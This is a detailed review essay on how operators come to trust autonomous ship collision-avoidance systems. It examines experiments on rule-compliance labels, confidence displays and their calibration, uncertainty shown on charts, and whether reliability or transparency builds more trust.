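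Some participants in the study also misunderstood suggestions that AIM hadn't fully labelled. AIM sometimes displayed a 360-degree turn as an emergency option without marking it as one, and some participants thought the turn was as good as the other suggestions. Others were in charge of a stand-on ship and couldn't understand why AIM suggested any manoeuvre. AIM was in fact suggesting that the ship stay on course for at least 15 minutes and turn only if the other ships had failed to act. Stating the ship's role and the condition for the turn would probably have resolved the confusion.

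Weber and colleagues judged that AIM probably influenced what participants did in 11 of 29 runs, and found no sign of influence in 16. They did not measure how acceptance depended on rule compliance. The participants were on a ship's bridge in perfect weather, and 15 of 19 were already positive about decision support, so an operator ashore might react differently.

*Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation in collision avoidance* (Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct comparison. In the study, 26 seafarers, including captains, officers and pilots, watched a simulated autonomous ship meet a container ship approaching from starboard. The autonomous ship turned to starboard in one version and to port in another. Both turns came at the usual time and avoided a collision, but trust was significantly higher after the starboard turn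 (p < 0.001). Trust also appeared lower when the ship turned to starboard very early or at the last moment, though the paper reports a clear statistical difference only for direction.

These seafarers may have been right to trust the ship less after the port turn. A system that breaks a rule without an obvious reason might do so again in a more dangerous encounter, even if the first manoeuvre ended well. However, the seafarers only gave ratings and could not intervene. Since trust predicts behaviour poorly, the experiment cannot show how many would have stopped the port turn.

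### Could a "compliant" label win acceptance for an unsafe manoeuvre?

If people prefer manoeuvres that follow the rules, they might accept a bad one because it is labelled as compliant, for example when the software checks only part of a rule. In the example with the ship 4 miles to the east, suppose that the aid compares two turns of 15 degrees. The left turn still has penalties of 0.2 for safety, 0.4 for efficiency and 1 for breaking the rule, for a total of 1.6. The right turn has the maximum safety penalty of 1, the same efficiency penalty and no rule penalty, for a total of 1.4. The aid therefore recommends turning right, and the ships pass about 100 metres apart, so large vessels could collide.

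An indicator that checked only the direction of the turn would mark this manoeuvre as compliant. An indicator that also checked Rule 8 would mark it as non-compliant, because the ships would not pass at a safe distance and a 15-degree turn might be too small for the other crew to notice. Neither indicator would warn of a fishing boat that the system had failed to detect.

Neither the student experiments nor the studies with navigators tested such a label. The closest evidence comes from Wickens and colleagues, who found that people accepted rule-following advice even where it reduced safety. Those participants recognised the rule themselves. Navigators can too, so a label might have little further effect on them, or it might discourage them from checking anything else.

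An experiment could settle this by showing operators the same rule-following manoeuvres with and without the label. Some would be safe, and others would lead towards a vessel that was visible on camera but that the system had missed. If the label increased acceptance of both kinds equally, it would have made operators more lenient without helping them tell safe manoeuvres from unsafe ones.

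## Do confidence displays help operators decide when to doubt the system?

A "compliant" label gives the operator a reason to accept a manoeuvre, but a confidence display can also give a reason to refuse one, because it shows how likely the system's output is to be right. The operator could then reserve careful checking for encounters where the system's confidence is low. In the experiments closest to ship supervision, however, people who saw confidence figures made no better decisions than people who did not. The reasons lay partly in the figures themselves and partly in what people could do after seeing them.

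### What the system is confident about

In the crossing encounter, the system might report 98 per cent confidence that the object to starboard is a ship, 90 per cent that the ship will be inside a certain area in ten minutes, and 85 per cent that a 40-degree turn to starboard is the best manoeuvre. These figures can differ widely, because a large ship may be easy to detect and still turn without warning.

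Confidence in a manoeuvre often rests on the assumption that the data on surrounding traffic are correct. *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (2026) makes this point about uncrewed vessels that learn to avoid collisions. Existing uncertainty measures describe the learned policy or its expected results, but they do not directly assess the estimates of other vessels' motion on which the policy depends.

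Suppose a system detects every relevant vessel in 90 per cent of encounters. When it does, it predicts their tracks well enough 95 per cent of the time, and when those predictions are good enough, it chooses the right manoeuvre 95 per cent of the time. All three steps succeed in about 81 per cent of encounters (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95), but a display that showed only confidence in the manoeuvre would read 95 per cent.

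Detection confidence scores cannot alert an operator to a missed vessel, because a detector scores only the objects it reports. *Frame-to-Panorama Localization and Context-Aware Sampling for Scene-Specific Ship Detection* (2026) tested a camera system in a marina. About 95 per cent of its detections were correct, but it found only about 90 per cent of the vessels. It sometimes missed vessels in extreme sun glare and larger vessels that were absent from its training images. If such a system missed the fishing boat on the new heading, the operator would see no low score to prompt a second look. A warning that the camera was facing into the sun would be more useful.

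### When a confidence figure is calibrated

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Of all the outputs marked 70 per cent, 70 per cent should be right. One encounter cannot show this, so engineers group many outputs by their stated confidence and compare each group with its actual success rate. The expected calibration error is the average gap:

expected calibration error = Σ (outputs in group / all outputs) × |success rate of group − average confidence of group|

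*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Perception in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) applies a version of this formula to underwater robots' vision. It also reports the largest gap in any group, because a small average gap can hide a large one in a single group.

Confidence figures can be well calibrated and still not help an operator decide when to doubt the system. A system that is right in 75 of 100 encounters could show "75%" beside every recommendation. Its calibration error would be zero, but the operator could not tell which 25 recommendations to doubt. To be useful, the figures also have to separate recommendations that are likely to be wrong from those that are almost certainly right.

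### Confidence figures for student navigators

*When Transparency Fails* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2022) first reported an experiment on confidence figures in collision avoidance, which their 2025 paper analyses more fully. Fifty-six students used Caskade, the aid described in the previous section. This time the aid recommended the wrong direction in 8 of the 32 encounters that required a turn. Half the students saw a percentage beside each recommendation, which the researchers told them was the aid's confidence that the manoeuvre was best for safety, efficiency and compliance with the rules.

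Pharmer and colleagues assigned the percentages themselves rather than taking them from the aid's calculations. They classed an encounter as hard if a left turn and a right turn would give similar passing distances, and they gave hard encounters lower percentages and more errors. They reasoned that rough seas or imprecise sensors would be most likely to mislead a real system when the two options were close.

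| | Confidence shown | Confidence not shown |
|---|---|---|
| All advice accepted | 75.3% | 72.2% |
| Correct advice accepted | 76.2% | 74.5% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 60.6% | 51.3% |
| Passing distance when advice was correct (pixels) | 50.0 | 47.8 |
| Trust rating (out of 10) | 7.2 | 8.1 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. (The paper says the first row covers only turns, but the row fits the other figures better if it also includes eight recommendations to stay on course.) With 28 students in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only a fairly large effect, of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Bayesian tests favoured "no difference" by about three to one for overall acceptance, but only about two to one for wrong advice. The results therefore make a large benefit unlikely but don't rule out a small one. They don't rule out some harm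 either, since the students who saw percentages accepted more of the wrong advice.

Assuming that rejecting advice meant turning the other way, students in both groups chose the better direction about two-thirds of the time. They would have done so 75 per cent of the time by accepting all the advice.

Across both groups, acceptance of the aid's advice fell from 80.6 per cent in easy encounters to 73.4 per cent in moderate ones and 64.3 per cent in hard ones. Pharmer and colleagues had expected people to rely on the aid more when the problem was harder. They suggest that students learned from the score after each encounter that the aid made more mistakes on hard problems, and so trusted it less there. This is plausible, but students rated their trust only once, at the end, which is not enough to confirm it. Part of the decline also reflects good judgement, because the aid gave wrong advice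 only in moderate and hard encounters. But acceptance of correct advice also fell between moderate and hard encounters. The paper does not report the decline for each group separately, so it is hard to say whether the displayed percentages contributed to it.

### How much the percentages could have helped

The percentages greatly understated the differences between encounters.

| Encounters | Stated confidence | Wrong recommendations | Actual success rate |
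|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hard | 65–69% | 5 (about 41%) | 58% |
| 11 moderate | 70–74% | 3 (27%) | 73% |
| 9 easy | 75–80% | 0 | 100% |

Using the midpoint of each band, the average stated confidence was about 72 per cent, close to the actual success rate of 75 per cent. But stated confidence was only about 10 points higher for easy encounters than for hard ones, while the success rate was 42 points higher. The expected calibration error was about 10 points, mostly because the figures for easy encounters were more than 20 points too low. The advice was right in all nine easy encounters, but a student who believed the display would have expected about two errors, and so had reason to doubt the advice.

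More accurate percentages might not have changed much. If an operator has only the confidence figure to go on, can only turn left or right, and regards both kinds of mistake as equally harmful, they should accept any recommendation that is more likely right than wrong, and even the hard recommendations were right 58 per cent of the time.

| Strategy | Hard (12) | Moderate (11) | Easy (9) | Correct turns out of 32 |
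|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 7 | 8 | 9 | 24 |
| Reject hard recommendations | 5 | 8 | 9 | 22 |
| Reject hard and moderate ones | 5 | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The best strategy is to accept every recommendation, with or without the display. This can change when one kind of error is more harmful than the other, as in the earlier decision rule. With no other evidence, the operator should reject a recommendation if wrongly accepting it would be more than p / (1 − p) times as harmful as wrongly rejecting it, where p is the probability that the recommendation is right.

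For the hard encounters, the system's actual success rate justified accepting a recommendation only if a wrong acceptance was less than 1.4 times as harmful as a wrong rejection. The stated confidence of 67 per cent raised that threshold to about 2. An operator who considered a wrong acceptance 1.7 times as harmful should therefore have rejected the hard recommendations, but would have accepted them by following the display.

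Confidence figures are more useful to someone who can check the aid's advice. Suppose a navigator judges each encounter independently and is right 70 per cent of the time, whatever its difficulty. If they know only that the aid is right 75 per cent of the time, they should follow it whenever the two disagree, which gives 24 correct turns out of 32. If they know the aid's success rate at each level of difficulty, they should follow their own judgement in hard encounters and the aid in the others, which gives an expected 25.4 correct turns (0.7 × 12 + 8 + 9).

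Even that small gain would depend on the navigator judging hard encounters as accurately as easy ones. In this experiment, the hard encounters were difficult for both people and the aid because the two turns led to similar passing distances. The aid's confidence percentage therefore fell when the students were least able to do better. A drop in the percentage might help more if it were caused by a faulty radar and the operator still had a clear view on camera.

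### Labels that made people more cautious

Tatasciore and colleagues tested well-calibrated confidence labels in their experiment with uncrewed vehicles, where the adviser was right 75 per cent of the time. For 67 of the 131 students, each recommendation was labelled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The researchers correctly told these students that recommendations with these labels were right 90 and 60 per cent of the time, respectively. Every student completed half of the 200 missions with a basic display and half with one that showed more of the adviser's reasoning.

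The fuller reasoning raised acceptance of correct advice from 86 to 91 per cent, and sensitivity (*d′*) from 1.81 to 2.15. Students also made correct decisions about a second faster, reported less workload and rated their trust higher, at 2.60 out of 5 rather than 2.41. However, they rejected no more of the wrong advice, so the gain in sensitivity came from accepting more of the correct advice.

The confidence labels had no overall effect on any of these measures. Sensitivity, for example, was 1.98 with labels and 1.99 without. The students' decisions under each label show that they did pay attention to the labels. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published rates.

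| | "Highly confident" | "Somewhat confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 91% | 87% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 64% | 74% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.80 | 1.87 |
| Bias (*c*; more negative means readier to accept) | −0.53 | −0.23 |
| Time for a correct decision | 10.3 s | 12.0 s |
| Students' final accuracy | 88% | 82% |
| Accuracy from accepting everything | 90% | 60% |

The label "somewhat confident" made students slower and more cautious, whether the advice was good or bad. Tatasciore and colleagues found no extra benefit from combining the labels with the fuller display. They had expected one because a low-confidence label might prompt students to study the adviser's reasoning at the right moments.

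The last two rows suggest why the labels had so little effect. These students could already do the task without advice, choosing the right vehicle about 83 per cent of the time in training. Checking the "somewhat confident" recommendations raised their accuracy from 60 to 82 per cent, but students without labels were checking them too. The one obvious improvement left was to stop overruling "highly confident" advice, which would have raised overall accuracy only from about 85 to 86 per cent. It might have saved more time, which would matter to an operator with other work to do.

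Labels can also make the remaining errors harder to catch. Students accepted 36 per cent of the wrong advice marked "highly confident", compared with 26 per cent of that marked "somewhat confident". Tatasciore and colleagues warn that this is a problem when the automation has missed something or cannot access it. A collision-avoidance system that missed the fishing boat might still report high confidence in the starboard turn.

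### Where confidence information has helped

The best-known result in favour of confidence displays comes from aviation. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator. A decision aid based on a neural network helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Fifteen pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other 15 saw a continually updated display of its confidence. Those who saw its confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work.

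Tatasciore and colleagues point out that low-confidence advice was right much less often in this experiment than in their own experiments with students. The pilots' aid was right 89 per cent of the time when its confidence was high, but only 25 per cent when it was low. If there is only one alternative response, a pilot who always rejects low-confidence advice will be right three times in four without examining anything else. Some pilots reported doing this, although it made them reject the low-confidence advice that was right. In the experiments with students, low-confidence advice was still right about 60 per cent of the time, so the label alone was no reason to reject it.

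Ship operators would probably be closer to the students' position. Designers are unlikely to let a collision-avoidance system propose a turn that they expect to be wrong three times in four, and would have it call the operator instead. Most of the manoeuvres the operator sees should therefore be more likely right than wrong, and the operator would need evidence other than the confidence display to know which to reject.

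The pilots could also change their response after seeing its effect, whereas Pharmer's students could not alter course again after choosing a turn. A ship's operator can watch whether the predicted passing distance grows as the ship turns, but a large ship responds slowly, which leaves less time for a second attempt. The pilots' expertise may have mattered too, since they were instructors and the students were new to their tasks.

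Graded alarms add an intermediate warning, such as "potentially too high", between "ok" and "too high". In experiments by Wiczorek and Manzey, people who were also doing another task performed better with graded alarms than with two-level ones. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people with less time to verify advice may depend more on confidence information to decide where to look. But in experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, where people judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots, an aid's certainty did not improve decisions, and it made no difference whether the aid expressed it as a rating, odds such as 39 to 1, or a percentage. Changing the format of a ship's confidence display may therefore do little if the operator has nothing to check it against.

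### Drawing uncertainty on the chart

A chart can show uncertainty about another ship's track as an area where the ship is likely to be. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar display for the system's own performance. It uses progress bars or heatmaps on the navigation chart to show how well path-following and collision avoidance can withstand the current level of noise, so that operators can assess their safety margins.

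There is some evidence from submarines that drawing uncertainty on a display helps. The crew of a submarine that only listens can tell the direction of another vessel but has to estimate its range, course and speed. Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2014), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, asked 15 naval officers to decide when they knew a vessel's position well enough to fire a torpedo. The officers hit the target 80 per cent of the time when the uncertainty was drawn and 62 per cent when possible positions were listed in a table. Experts did equally well with either display, but non-experts did better with the drawing, hitting the target 75 per cent of the time.

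Both displays showed uncertainty, so the experiment did not test whether seeing it helps operators. The drawing also contained slightly more information than the table. The paper reports 37 outcomes, although 15 officers with one scenario per display should have produced 30. The earlier *Effects of Graphic and Verbal Probability Information* (Kirschenbaum and Arruda, 1994) found that submarine officers estimated range better with a drawing than with words, but only when the ocean was noisy and the system modelled the environment properly.

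In *Perceiving uncertainty* (2026), a pilot study, 18 people planned paths for underwater vehicles over a map of uncertainty about depth. How the map showed uncertainty affected how often they redrew a path, and moderate settings worked best. Much of the new research on ships concerns the predictions themselves. *HARBOR* (2026) generates a heatmap of a vessel's likely future positions, based on typical movements in about 7 million AIS messages recorded along the US coast in one day.

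Jurkus, Venskus and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Maritime Safety*, checked how often such areas contain the ship. They trained 20 neural networks on six months of AIS data from the Baltic Sea. Each network used 30 minutes of a ship's track to predict the next 20 minutes. The average error grew from 30 metres at the start of the prediction to 730 metres at the end. In the crossing encounter, an error of several hundred metres would matter a great deal if neither ship turned, because they would pass only about 500 metres apart, but much less after the prompt starboard turn, which leaves more than 3 kilometres between the ships.

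Jurkus and colleagues then drew several kinds of area around the predictions, all nominally at the 95 per cent level. The narrowest, confidence intervals, did not contain a single complete 20-minute track, because they describe how precisely the researchers know the average of the 20 predictions, not where the ship will go. The researchers got the best results from conformal regions, whose radius they set large enough to contain 95 per cent of the prediction errors on tracks the networks had not trained on. The same technique brought nominal 95 per cent areas close to their stated level for road vehicles, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026).

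A conformal region can still be wrong in particular situations. In one example, the regions for two ships' positions four minutes ahead were almost identical circles with a radius of about 310 metres, because their size was based on past errors at that time horizon, not on what each ship was doing. Circles that contain 95 per cent of all ships may contain a smaller share of those about to turn, which an operator most needs to anticipate.

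The two ships in the example were the *Scot Carrier* and the *Karin Hoej*, which collided near the Danish island of Bornholm in December 2021. About 36 minutes beforehand, their courses and speeds indicated that they would pass 0.53 nautical miles (nearly a kilometre) apart at their closest point. A few minutes before the collision, the conformal regions overlapped enough to give a "collision probability" of almost 40 per cent, while the same calculation with confidence intervals gave zero.

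Jurkus and colleagues calculate that 40 per cent by dividing the area where the two regions overlap by the total area they cover, so an operator should not read it as a calibrated chance of collision. If both ships' regions were the same circle, 600 metres across, the score would be 100 per cent, even though the ships could pass hundreds of metres apart. The score may still be a useful warning that the tracks are converging. To present it as a probability, the designers would first have to check what share of encounters with a score of 40 per cent end in a collision.

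## Do reliability and predictability build more trust than transparency does?

Operators learn about a ship both from a display of confidence figures, planned tracks and rule numbers, and from watching the ship handle one encounter after another. Researchers disagree about which matters more for trust.

Some hold that trust follows observed performance. They expect an operator who has seen a ship give way correctly 200 times to trust it, whether or not the screen shows the reasons for its actions. Others hold that trust requires understanding, because a good record doesn't reliably show how the ship will handle an encounter unlike any before. A third view is that transparency and reliability overlap. Showing the ship's planned track on the chart and having it give way consistently both help the operator predict what it will do, so they may build trust in the same way.

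### Evidence from a simulated milk plant

The classic evidence for the importance of performance comes from a simulated milk pasteurisation plant rather than from ships. Muir and Moray (1996) asked people to supervise the plant, where they could work a pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. The operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust significantly, even an error that did not affect the plant's overall performance. When operators trusted the automation more, they used it more and monitored it less.

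When one function of an automatic component performed poorly, operators also lost trust in another function of that component, but not in separate components. Someone supervising a ship who noticed that a tracker gave poor estimates of other vessels' speeds might therefore also doubt its estimates of their courses, but not the engine monitoring.

Muir and Moray also tested which of three beliefs best predicted trust as operators gained experience. Muir had adapted these from research on close relationships between people:

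- predictability, the consistency of the machine's actions
- dependability, how far the operator can rely on the machine as a whole
- faith, the expectation that the machine will cope with future situations for which there is no evidence yet

Muir expected trust to depend first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith. The results were the reverse, with faith the best predictor of trust at the start and predictability the best at the end.

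Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, repeated the experiment with 12 male students in Japan. (This is not the Lee of Lee and See.) Three students let the plant crash, so the analysis covers nine. The table shows the proportion of the variation in overall trust that each belief accounted for, from 0 to 1.

| When the students gave their ratings | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
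|---|---|---|---|
| After first using the automatic pump | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| After the first training session | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| After the last training session | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| In the main experiment, with no errors | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

Dependability was the best predictor of trust every time. But the students rated dependability by how far they could count on the pump to do its job, and trust by how far they trusted it. These questions are nearly the same, so a close match between the answers is not very informative. At two of the four points, predictability and dependability were also too closely correlated for the analysis to separate them.

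FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, classes Lee's published version of this experiment as a failed replication. The order of the three beliefs did not replicate. The more general claim that trust follows performance could still hold, since counting on a pump to do its job is also a judgement about performance.

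Another of Lee's results fits that claim less well. The pump delivered either the requested flow, 10 per cent too much, or a randomly varying amount, and the display could be wrong in similar ways. Pump errors had no significant effect on overall trust, but a randomly varying display did, with average trust of 75 out of 100 compared with 83 for an accurate one. Nine people are too few to establish that pump errors don't matter. Most of the students noticed that something was wrong but couldn't say whether the fault was in the pump or the display. A remote operator could easily have the same difficulty, because noisy position data may make a vessel that steers well seem erratic.

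Neither version of the experiment included explanations, so neither compares performance with transparency. Reviews cover more factors. Song and colleagues cite a 2011 meta-analysis by the psychologist Peter Hancock and others, which concluded that a robot's performance and attributes contributed significantly to people's trust, while the environment played a moderate role. The review by Patton and Wickens also found that higher reliability raised trust ratings. These findings are good evidence that performance matters, but weaker evidence that it matters more than transparency, partly because "performance" is such a broad category. Lee and See, for example, include predictability in it, and a better display can make a machine more predictable without any change to the machine itself.

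### Signallers who left the automation alone

People who have worked with a system for years may trust it for different reasons than students who are new to it. Lee contrasts the laboratory results with a field study of 21 professional rail signallers in Britain, each with at least five years' experience of a system that sets train routes automatically from the timetable. Signallers can switch the system off, but they usually let it run and step in to force or prevent particular decisions. For 90 minutes, an observer recorded what the signaller was doing every five seconds. The signallers also rated 19 statements about the system.

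Signallers who worked at the same desk at the same time of day handled almost identical traffic, but some intervened far more than others. Across all the observations, the share of time spent intervening ranged from 1 to 19 per cent. The researchers compared the eight signallers who intervened least, relative to others at the same desk, with the five who intervened most. The eight trusted the system more, rated its feedback and predictability higher, and agreed more strongly that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. The groups also differed on one of the statements about reliability, but on none of those about competence.

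The researchers concluded that understanding and feedback may matter more than reliability or competence in real safety-critical systems. The comparison cannot fully support this, because all the signallers used the same system, so differences in its reliability could hardly explain why some trusted it more. The study shows that understanding distinguishes people who trust equally reliable automation more from those who trust it less, but not what would happen to their trust if the automation became less reliable.

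The individual results are also uncertain. The researchers compared 19 statements with three kinds of activity (monitoring, intervening and time away from signalling), and about three of those 57 tests would be significant by chance. Nine were significant, so there is probably a real pattern, but some of the nine may be due to chance. Milk plant operators with less trust monitored more, but there was no sign of this among the signallers. The researchers did not judge which interventions were necessary, so the eight may have been leaving good decisions alone or missing bad ones.

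The signallers had to learn how the system behaves by watching it, because it does not show which route it will set next. They agreed that it performed well in normal running but strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption. Calibrated trust requires this kind of distinction, and they seem to have drawn it from experience. The study therefore gives some support to the view that trust requires understanding, but much less to the idea that a designer can supply this understanding by adding explanations to a screen.

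### A robot that left its planned route

Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, varied both transparency and results in one experiment. Eighty-two people, mostly university students, followed a four-legged robot through a virtual military mission to collect supplies. Beforehand, they watched a video of the planned route and completed a training run in which the robot kept to it. During the mission itself, the robot suddenly left the route.

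The robot gave half the participants spoken updates and explained that it had found a faster way because the river had dried up. It said nothing to the rest. Half of each group then learned that the shortcut had brought them to the destination two minutes early, while the others learned that the riverbed had turned to quicksand and the mission had failed. The participants rated the robot's trustworthiness from 1 to 7 at four points in the mission.

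The effect sizes in the table are η² values, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside.

| | Explanation or silence | Success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating over the mission | 5.1 and 4.3 | 5.0 and 4.4 |
| Effect size for the average rating | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Effect size for how ratings changed during the mission | 0.14 | 0.28 |
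| Difference in the final rating | 0.8 | 1.6 |

From the averages, transparency appears to matter about twice as much as the outcome. But participants knew the outcome only when they gave the last of the four ratings, so the averages understate its effect. In that last rating, success or failure made twice as much difference as explanation or silence. (The true ratio is probably somewhat smaller, because the groups that went on to succeed had apparently rated the robot slightly higher from the start.)

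The explanation had its largest effect just after the robot left the route. Trust fell among participants who had heard nothing and held steady among those who had heard the reason, leaving the two groups 1.2 points apart. However, the robot's later failure reduced trust by about as much whether or not it had explained itself. Kox and colleagues had expected people to forgive a robot that communicated, and concluded that people weigh the outcome at least as heavily as the process.

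In the failed missions, the robot's explanation was also wrong, since the river had not fully dried up. Even so, participants who heard it seem to have trusted the robot more at the end than those whose robot failed without giving an explanation. The explanation protected trust without making that trust more accurate. A ship's operator could be similarly reassured by reading that a turn will increase the passing distance, even when the system has missed a fishing boat.

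The experiment is a limited guide to ships. One mission cannot show reliability, which is how often a system succeeds. The participants had to follow the robot and could not overrule it. The robot that gave no reasons also had no voice, and a voice alone might raise trust. Kox and colleagues think the voice is unlikely to explain their result, because the updates made no difference during training.

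### When transparency adds nothing to predictability

That lack of effect in training is some of the best evidence for the third view. The talking robot described each turn as it made it, but everyone had already seen the route. Kox and colleagues suggest that the updates had no value while events went to plan, and that people needed an explanation only when the robot did something unexpected. In the earlier robot experiment by Chen and colleagues, trust was highest when the display included predictions. In both cases, being able to foresee what the machine will do seems to build trust, and people can gain this ability from a demonstration, a display or, like the signallers, years of practice.

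If reliability and predictability build more trust than transparency does, transparency should do little for an operator who watches the same ship make the same turn every day. It should do more for new operators, and for all operators when the ship does something unusual. For example, a ship that has always turned to starboard in crossings might plan to slow down instead because a shoal leaves it no room to turn. An operator who relies on its record will expect the turn and may think the ship has failed when it doesn't turn. Displaying the planned speed would correct this expectation, and a short rationale would explain the change.

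A ship's consistent behaviour lets the operator predict only the kinds of thing it has done before. A display of the ship's planned track can also make a bad manoeuvre predictable. If the track crosses close ahead of another ship, the operator knows what is about to happen and should trust the system less. Transparency that works will therefore sometimes lower trust, which is a reason not to judge a display by whether it raises trust ratings.

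### Seafarers watching an autonomous ship

Song and colleagues ran the maritime experiment that measured trust in most detail. In a full ship simulator with radar and an electronic chart, 26 seafarers watched a supposedly autonomous 225-metre bulk carrier as a container ship approached it from starboard. The bulk carrier turned either to starboard, as the COLREGs require, or to port. An experienced ship handler was actually steering it, following a fixed plan for each run.

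After each run, the seafarers rated, on a scale of 1 to 7, how much they had trusted the ship at each of five stages. Trust was steady at the start and during routine navigation. It fell when the ship decided how to avoid the other vessel and stayed low while it carried out the manoeuvre. By the end, trust had only partly recovered, even though the ship avoided a collision every time.

The fall in trust was small, although Song and colleagues describe it as sharp. The average ratings for the five stages all lay between 3.62 and 3.94, while individual ratings typically differed from the average by about 1.5 points. The differences between stages were statistically significant because the same people rated every stage. Participants gave all five ratings after the encounter, when they knew how it had ended, so the pattern shows how they remembered their trust.

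There was no evidence that the fall depended on which manoeuvre the ship made (p = 0.725). This suggests that seafarers become warier when a ship starts to act for itself, even if it does the right thing. Displaying the ship's plan might help most at that moment, but the experiment did not test this, because the seafarers were not shown the ship's reasoning in any run.

Trust seemed lower after very early turns, even though they leave extra room, which fits the idea that seafarers trust a ship that does what they expect. This result calls for caution because timing made no clear statistical difference, and because the seafarers saw the early and late turns in a second round, after they had all watched the ship break the rules once. That memory may have lowered their ratings.

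The seafarers also answered one question on each of five aspects of trust:

- dependability: could they count on the ship to avoid collisions?
- predictability: was its behaviour predictable from standard maritime practice?
- anthropomorphism: did it act as a well-trained human operator would?
- faith: would it cope with all collision situations?
- safety: how unsafe did they feel?

Song and colleagues used factor analysis, which looks for groups of answers that rise and fall together. The first four questions formed one group, which they called system competence, and it accounted for 68 per cent of the variation. Safety formed a separate factor, which they called situational safety, and it accounted for another 21 per cent. Perceived competence was moderately correlated with trust at every stage (0.51 to 0.64), while safety was related to trust only at the start.

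The split between competence and safety may be partly due to wording. Safety was the only aspect worded negatively in the questionnaire, and people often misread such questions or answer them differently. The grouping of the other four aspects is more useful because it shows that seafarers who found the ship dependable also tended to find it predictable and similar to a good human officer. Their answers therefore cannot show which of these qualities built their trust. It may not be possible to separate these qualities for seafarers, because the question about predictability used standard maritime practice as the benchmark, and seafarers also consider a ship that follows standard practice competent.

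Experience may matter as well. The seafarers with less than five years at sea reported high and fairly stable trust, while those with more than eight years reported lower trust at the start, and it fell slightly over time. The first group had only five people, so this only weakly suggests that the experiments with students overestimate how readily officers will trust a ship.

### What officers and operators ask for

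Much larger surveys give a similar picture of what seafarers value. Asbjørn Lein Aalberg's doctoral thesis, *Safety Implications of Maritime Bridge Officers' Trust in Automated and Autonomous Technology* (2026), combines observations and interviews on highly automated Norwegian car ferries with a survey of 2,016 bridge officers on Norwegian ships. Officers generally trusted the automation they already had and regarded it as an extension of their tools. They came to trust a system when they saw it meet their professional standards, such as good seamanship. Officers strongly committed to the profession, in particular, did not trust future autonomous ships to be safe.

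Officers may trust what they have seen working and doubt what they have not, which would suggest that performance builds more trust than transparency. Aalberg also suggests that officers may mistrust autonomous ships because they fear the ships will make seamanship and professional judgement less important. If so, neither a good safety record nor a better display would remove their mistrust entirely.

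About half of the officers (1,009) also wrote answers in their own words. Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik identified 12 topics in these answers that concern the safe introduction of automation, and Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* lists them with examples. The first is a general need for reliability and for human control of automation. Several others develop the same two themes: the reliability of automation (third), the ability to override it (fourth), a continued human presence (fifth) and backup systems (eighth). The list does not include frequencies, so the first topic was not necessarily the most common concern. Aalberg was surprised by how many officers worried most about losing their own skills.

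None of the 12 topics is about explanations. The closest, tenth of the 12, is a request for user-friendly systems and training. But the officers were writing about safety in general, and few people think to ask for a kind of display they have never used. What people say they want also depends heavily on what the researcher asks. When asked directly, the students in the study by Madsen and colleagues considered it very important to understand the system's reasoning.

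One officer said they would not want to meet an autonomous ship in waves of more than 4 metres if it did not take the bad-weather route that crewed ships use. Explanations in the remote operations centre would not help, because the people who need to predict the ship's behaviour are on the bridge of another ship.

Lynch (2025), in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, interviewed people who had operated uncrewed vessels, and they wanted both dependable behaviour and transparency. Lynch's resulting principles for design and training include that the relevant authority should certify a system after full testing, and that operators should have enough time with it to learn how it normally behaves. Lynch warns that an operator who has worked with an unreliable system may be slow to accept the next one.

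Under other principles, the display should show the planned route and the order of tasks, so that the operator can compare the vessel's actions with its plan, and it should indicate the next action. Operators should not need to know the detailed inner workings. These requirements mostly make the vessel predictable, and they omit much of what a full explanation would contain. Song and colleagues similarly summarise related work by Lynch on trust as showing that operators of highly automated vessels rely on precise feedback and transparent behaviour.

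These are all stated preferences, and people do not always act on them. The participants who kept further away from autonomous ships in the simulator had favourable opinions of them, and they also kept further away when they didn't know how a ship was controlled. Conceição and colleagues suggest that they were giving themselves more time and distance to assess an unfamiliar situation. If so, their favourable opinion of the technology did not make up for being unable to predict what a particular ship would do.

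### Trust that does not help to find the error

Reliability and transparency help calibrate trust in different ways. A more reliable ship deserves more trust, but if its few errors look just like its successes, the operator is no better at spotting them than before. Transparency can help the operator spot individual errors if the display reveals them.

In an invented example, a ship has 1,000 encounters and proposes the right manoeuvre in 95 per cent of them. The operator cannot tell which proposals are wrong and accepts them all. The owner could improve the software until it is right 98 per cent of the time, or install a display that lets the operator catch half of the wrong manoeuvres but also leads them to reject 1 per cent of the right ones.

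| | Wrong manoeuvres carried out | Right manoeuvres rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50 | 0 |
| More reliable software | 20 | 0 |
| Better display | 25 | about 10 |
| Both | 10 | about 10 |

Either improvement would prevent at least half of the wrong manoeuvres, but they would probably have opposite effects on trust questionnaire ratings. Operators would rate the more reliable ship higher. They might rate the ship with the better display lower, because they would now see mistakes they had previously missed. A researcher who compared only the ratings would conclude that reliability builds trust and transparency does not. That might be true, but it would not justify leaving out the display, which would still prevent wrong manoeuvres.

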